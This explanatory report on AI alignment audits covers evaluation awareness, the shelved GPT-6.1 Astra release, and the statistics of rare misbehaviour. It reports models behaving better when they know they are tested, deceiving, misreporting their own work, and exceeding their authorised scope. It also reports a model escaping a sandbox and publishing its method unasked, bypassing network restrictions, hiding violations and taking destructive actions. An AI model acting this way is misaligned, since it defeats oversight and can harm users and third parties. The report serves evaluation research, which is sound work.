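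Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested in 29% of conversations, which would not be enough to explain its improvement over Opus 4.6. Even if Opus 4.6 recognised no tests, and Mythos Preview behaved perfectly when it recognised one and exactly like Opus 4.6 otherwise, its rate of misbehaviour would be only 29% lower than Opus 4.6's. The measured rates fell by more than half. This argument fails if the tool missed many cases of recognition, or if the model mostly recognised the scenarios in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. Awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown and high-stakes autonomy, though Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on these.

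### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether test awareness changes behaviour, Anthropic recorded the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview on pairs of similar prompts. In each pair, only one prompt involved an agent that recognised a test. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction that represents test awareness. The researchers weakened this direction during the audit and measured what changed. They did the same with directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed, and, as a control, with directions unrelated to alignment.

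Weakening each of the three directions made the model voice less awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with misuse rose most, while deception rose only slightly and scored no higher than 4 out of 10 in any transcript. Awareness of being tested therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But even with that awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did in the ordinary audit, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

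The main weakness of this experiment is that it may not have suppressed all of the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic made the suppression about as strong as it could without garbling the model's output. *Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, encountered the same problem in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions before acting. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that covert actions, which include withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, fell roughly 30-fold. The two organisations also found that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. By the formula above, that rise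 could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour by at most 19%, unless the model mainly recognises the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave. The rise also shows that awareness can change greatly while a single model is being trained, so even two versions of the same model may not be comparable.

### The decline in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Astra models did not improve steadily. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at keeping to actions the user had authorised. Later that month, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because that model had done worse in internal tests.

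*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised scope without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. This persistence may be connected to its tendency to exceed its scope, since a model trained to overcome obstacles may also disregard limits.

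Neither OpenAI's reported statements nor the press accounts give the size of the decline, the number of tests or a margin of error. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests that it narrowly missed OpenAI's standard for release. The decline from GPT-6 Astra could have been small, or it could have been large if GPT-6 Astra was far above that standard.

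Awareness of being tested also makes the comparison harder. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises doubts about its good results. If GPT-6.1 Astra recognised less often that it was being tested, it could have scored worse without behaving worse in actual use.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause but keep the same base model for later GPT-6 versions. This suggests OpenAI expects further training to fix the problem. The case also reveals a bias in published safety scores. If developers withhold the models that do worst and publish no figures for them, the scores of released models will show fewer and smaller declines than occurred.

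### Rare acts and the number of trials

An average audit score can fall from one model to the next while the worst behaviour gets worse. Suppose an audit scores harmless sessions 1 and gives higher scores to more harmful ones. An older model scores 3 in a tenth of its sessions and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. A newer model scores 10 in one session in a thousand and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.009. The newer model has the lower average, but its worst session is more serious than any of the older model's.

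The number of incidents also depends on how much people use a model. If the rate of misbehaviour halves but use grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model but probably also its riskiest, because people give a more capable model harder tasks, more access and less supervision.

Early versions of the model caused a few dozen significant incidents during testing and internal use. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape a sandbox and notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In training, the model bypassed network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes. Clear cases of it hiding a violation appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts.

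An audit can easily miss acts this rare. If an act has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, so zero events in 300 trials are consistent with a true rate of about 1%.

| True rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing the act | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 sessions |
|---|---|---|
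| 1% | 300 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 21% |
| One in a million | 3 million | 0.2% |

Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. The tests missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic said this was partly because the behaviours were rare and partly because the investigator had difficulty simulating very long sessions.

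Repeating a scenario provides less information than testing a different one. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted all ten browser attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.23%. If the scenario largely determines the outcome, there are effectively 129 trials, and up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Anthropic recorded one successful attempt against Opus 4.8 in the same test, so the change from one success to none is not evidence of improvement.

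Comparing two rare rates takes even more sessions. An auditor would need about 470,000 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.01% to 0.005% at the usual 5% significance level. Only monitoring of training or real use is likely to provide that many.

Monitoring also finds actions that an audit's scenarios may not cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects. Calculating the rate of such incidents also requires knowing how many opportunities there were for them to occur.

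Testers can make rare actions more common by starting from situations likely to produce them. In one test, Anthropic gave models an unfinished task that was hard to complete without side effects, put them under time pressure and gave them no one to ask. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier model. Estimating the rate in everyday use would require knowing how often such situations arise.
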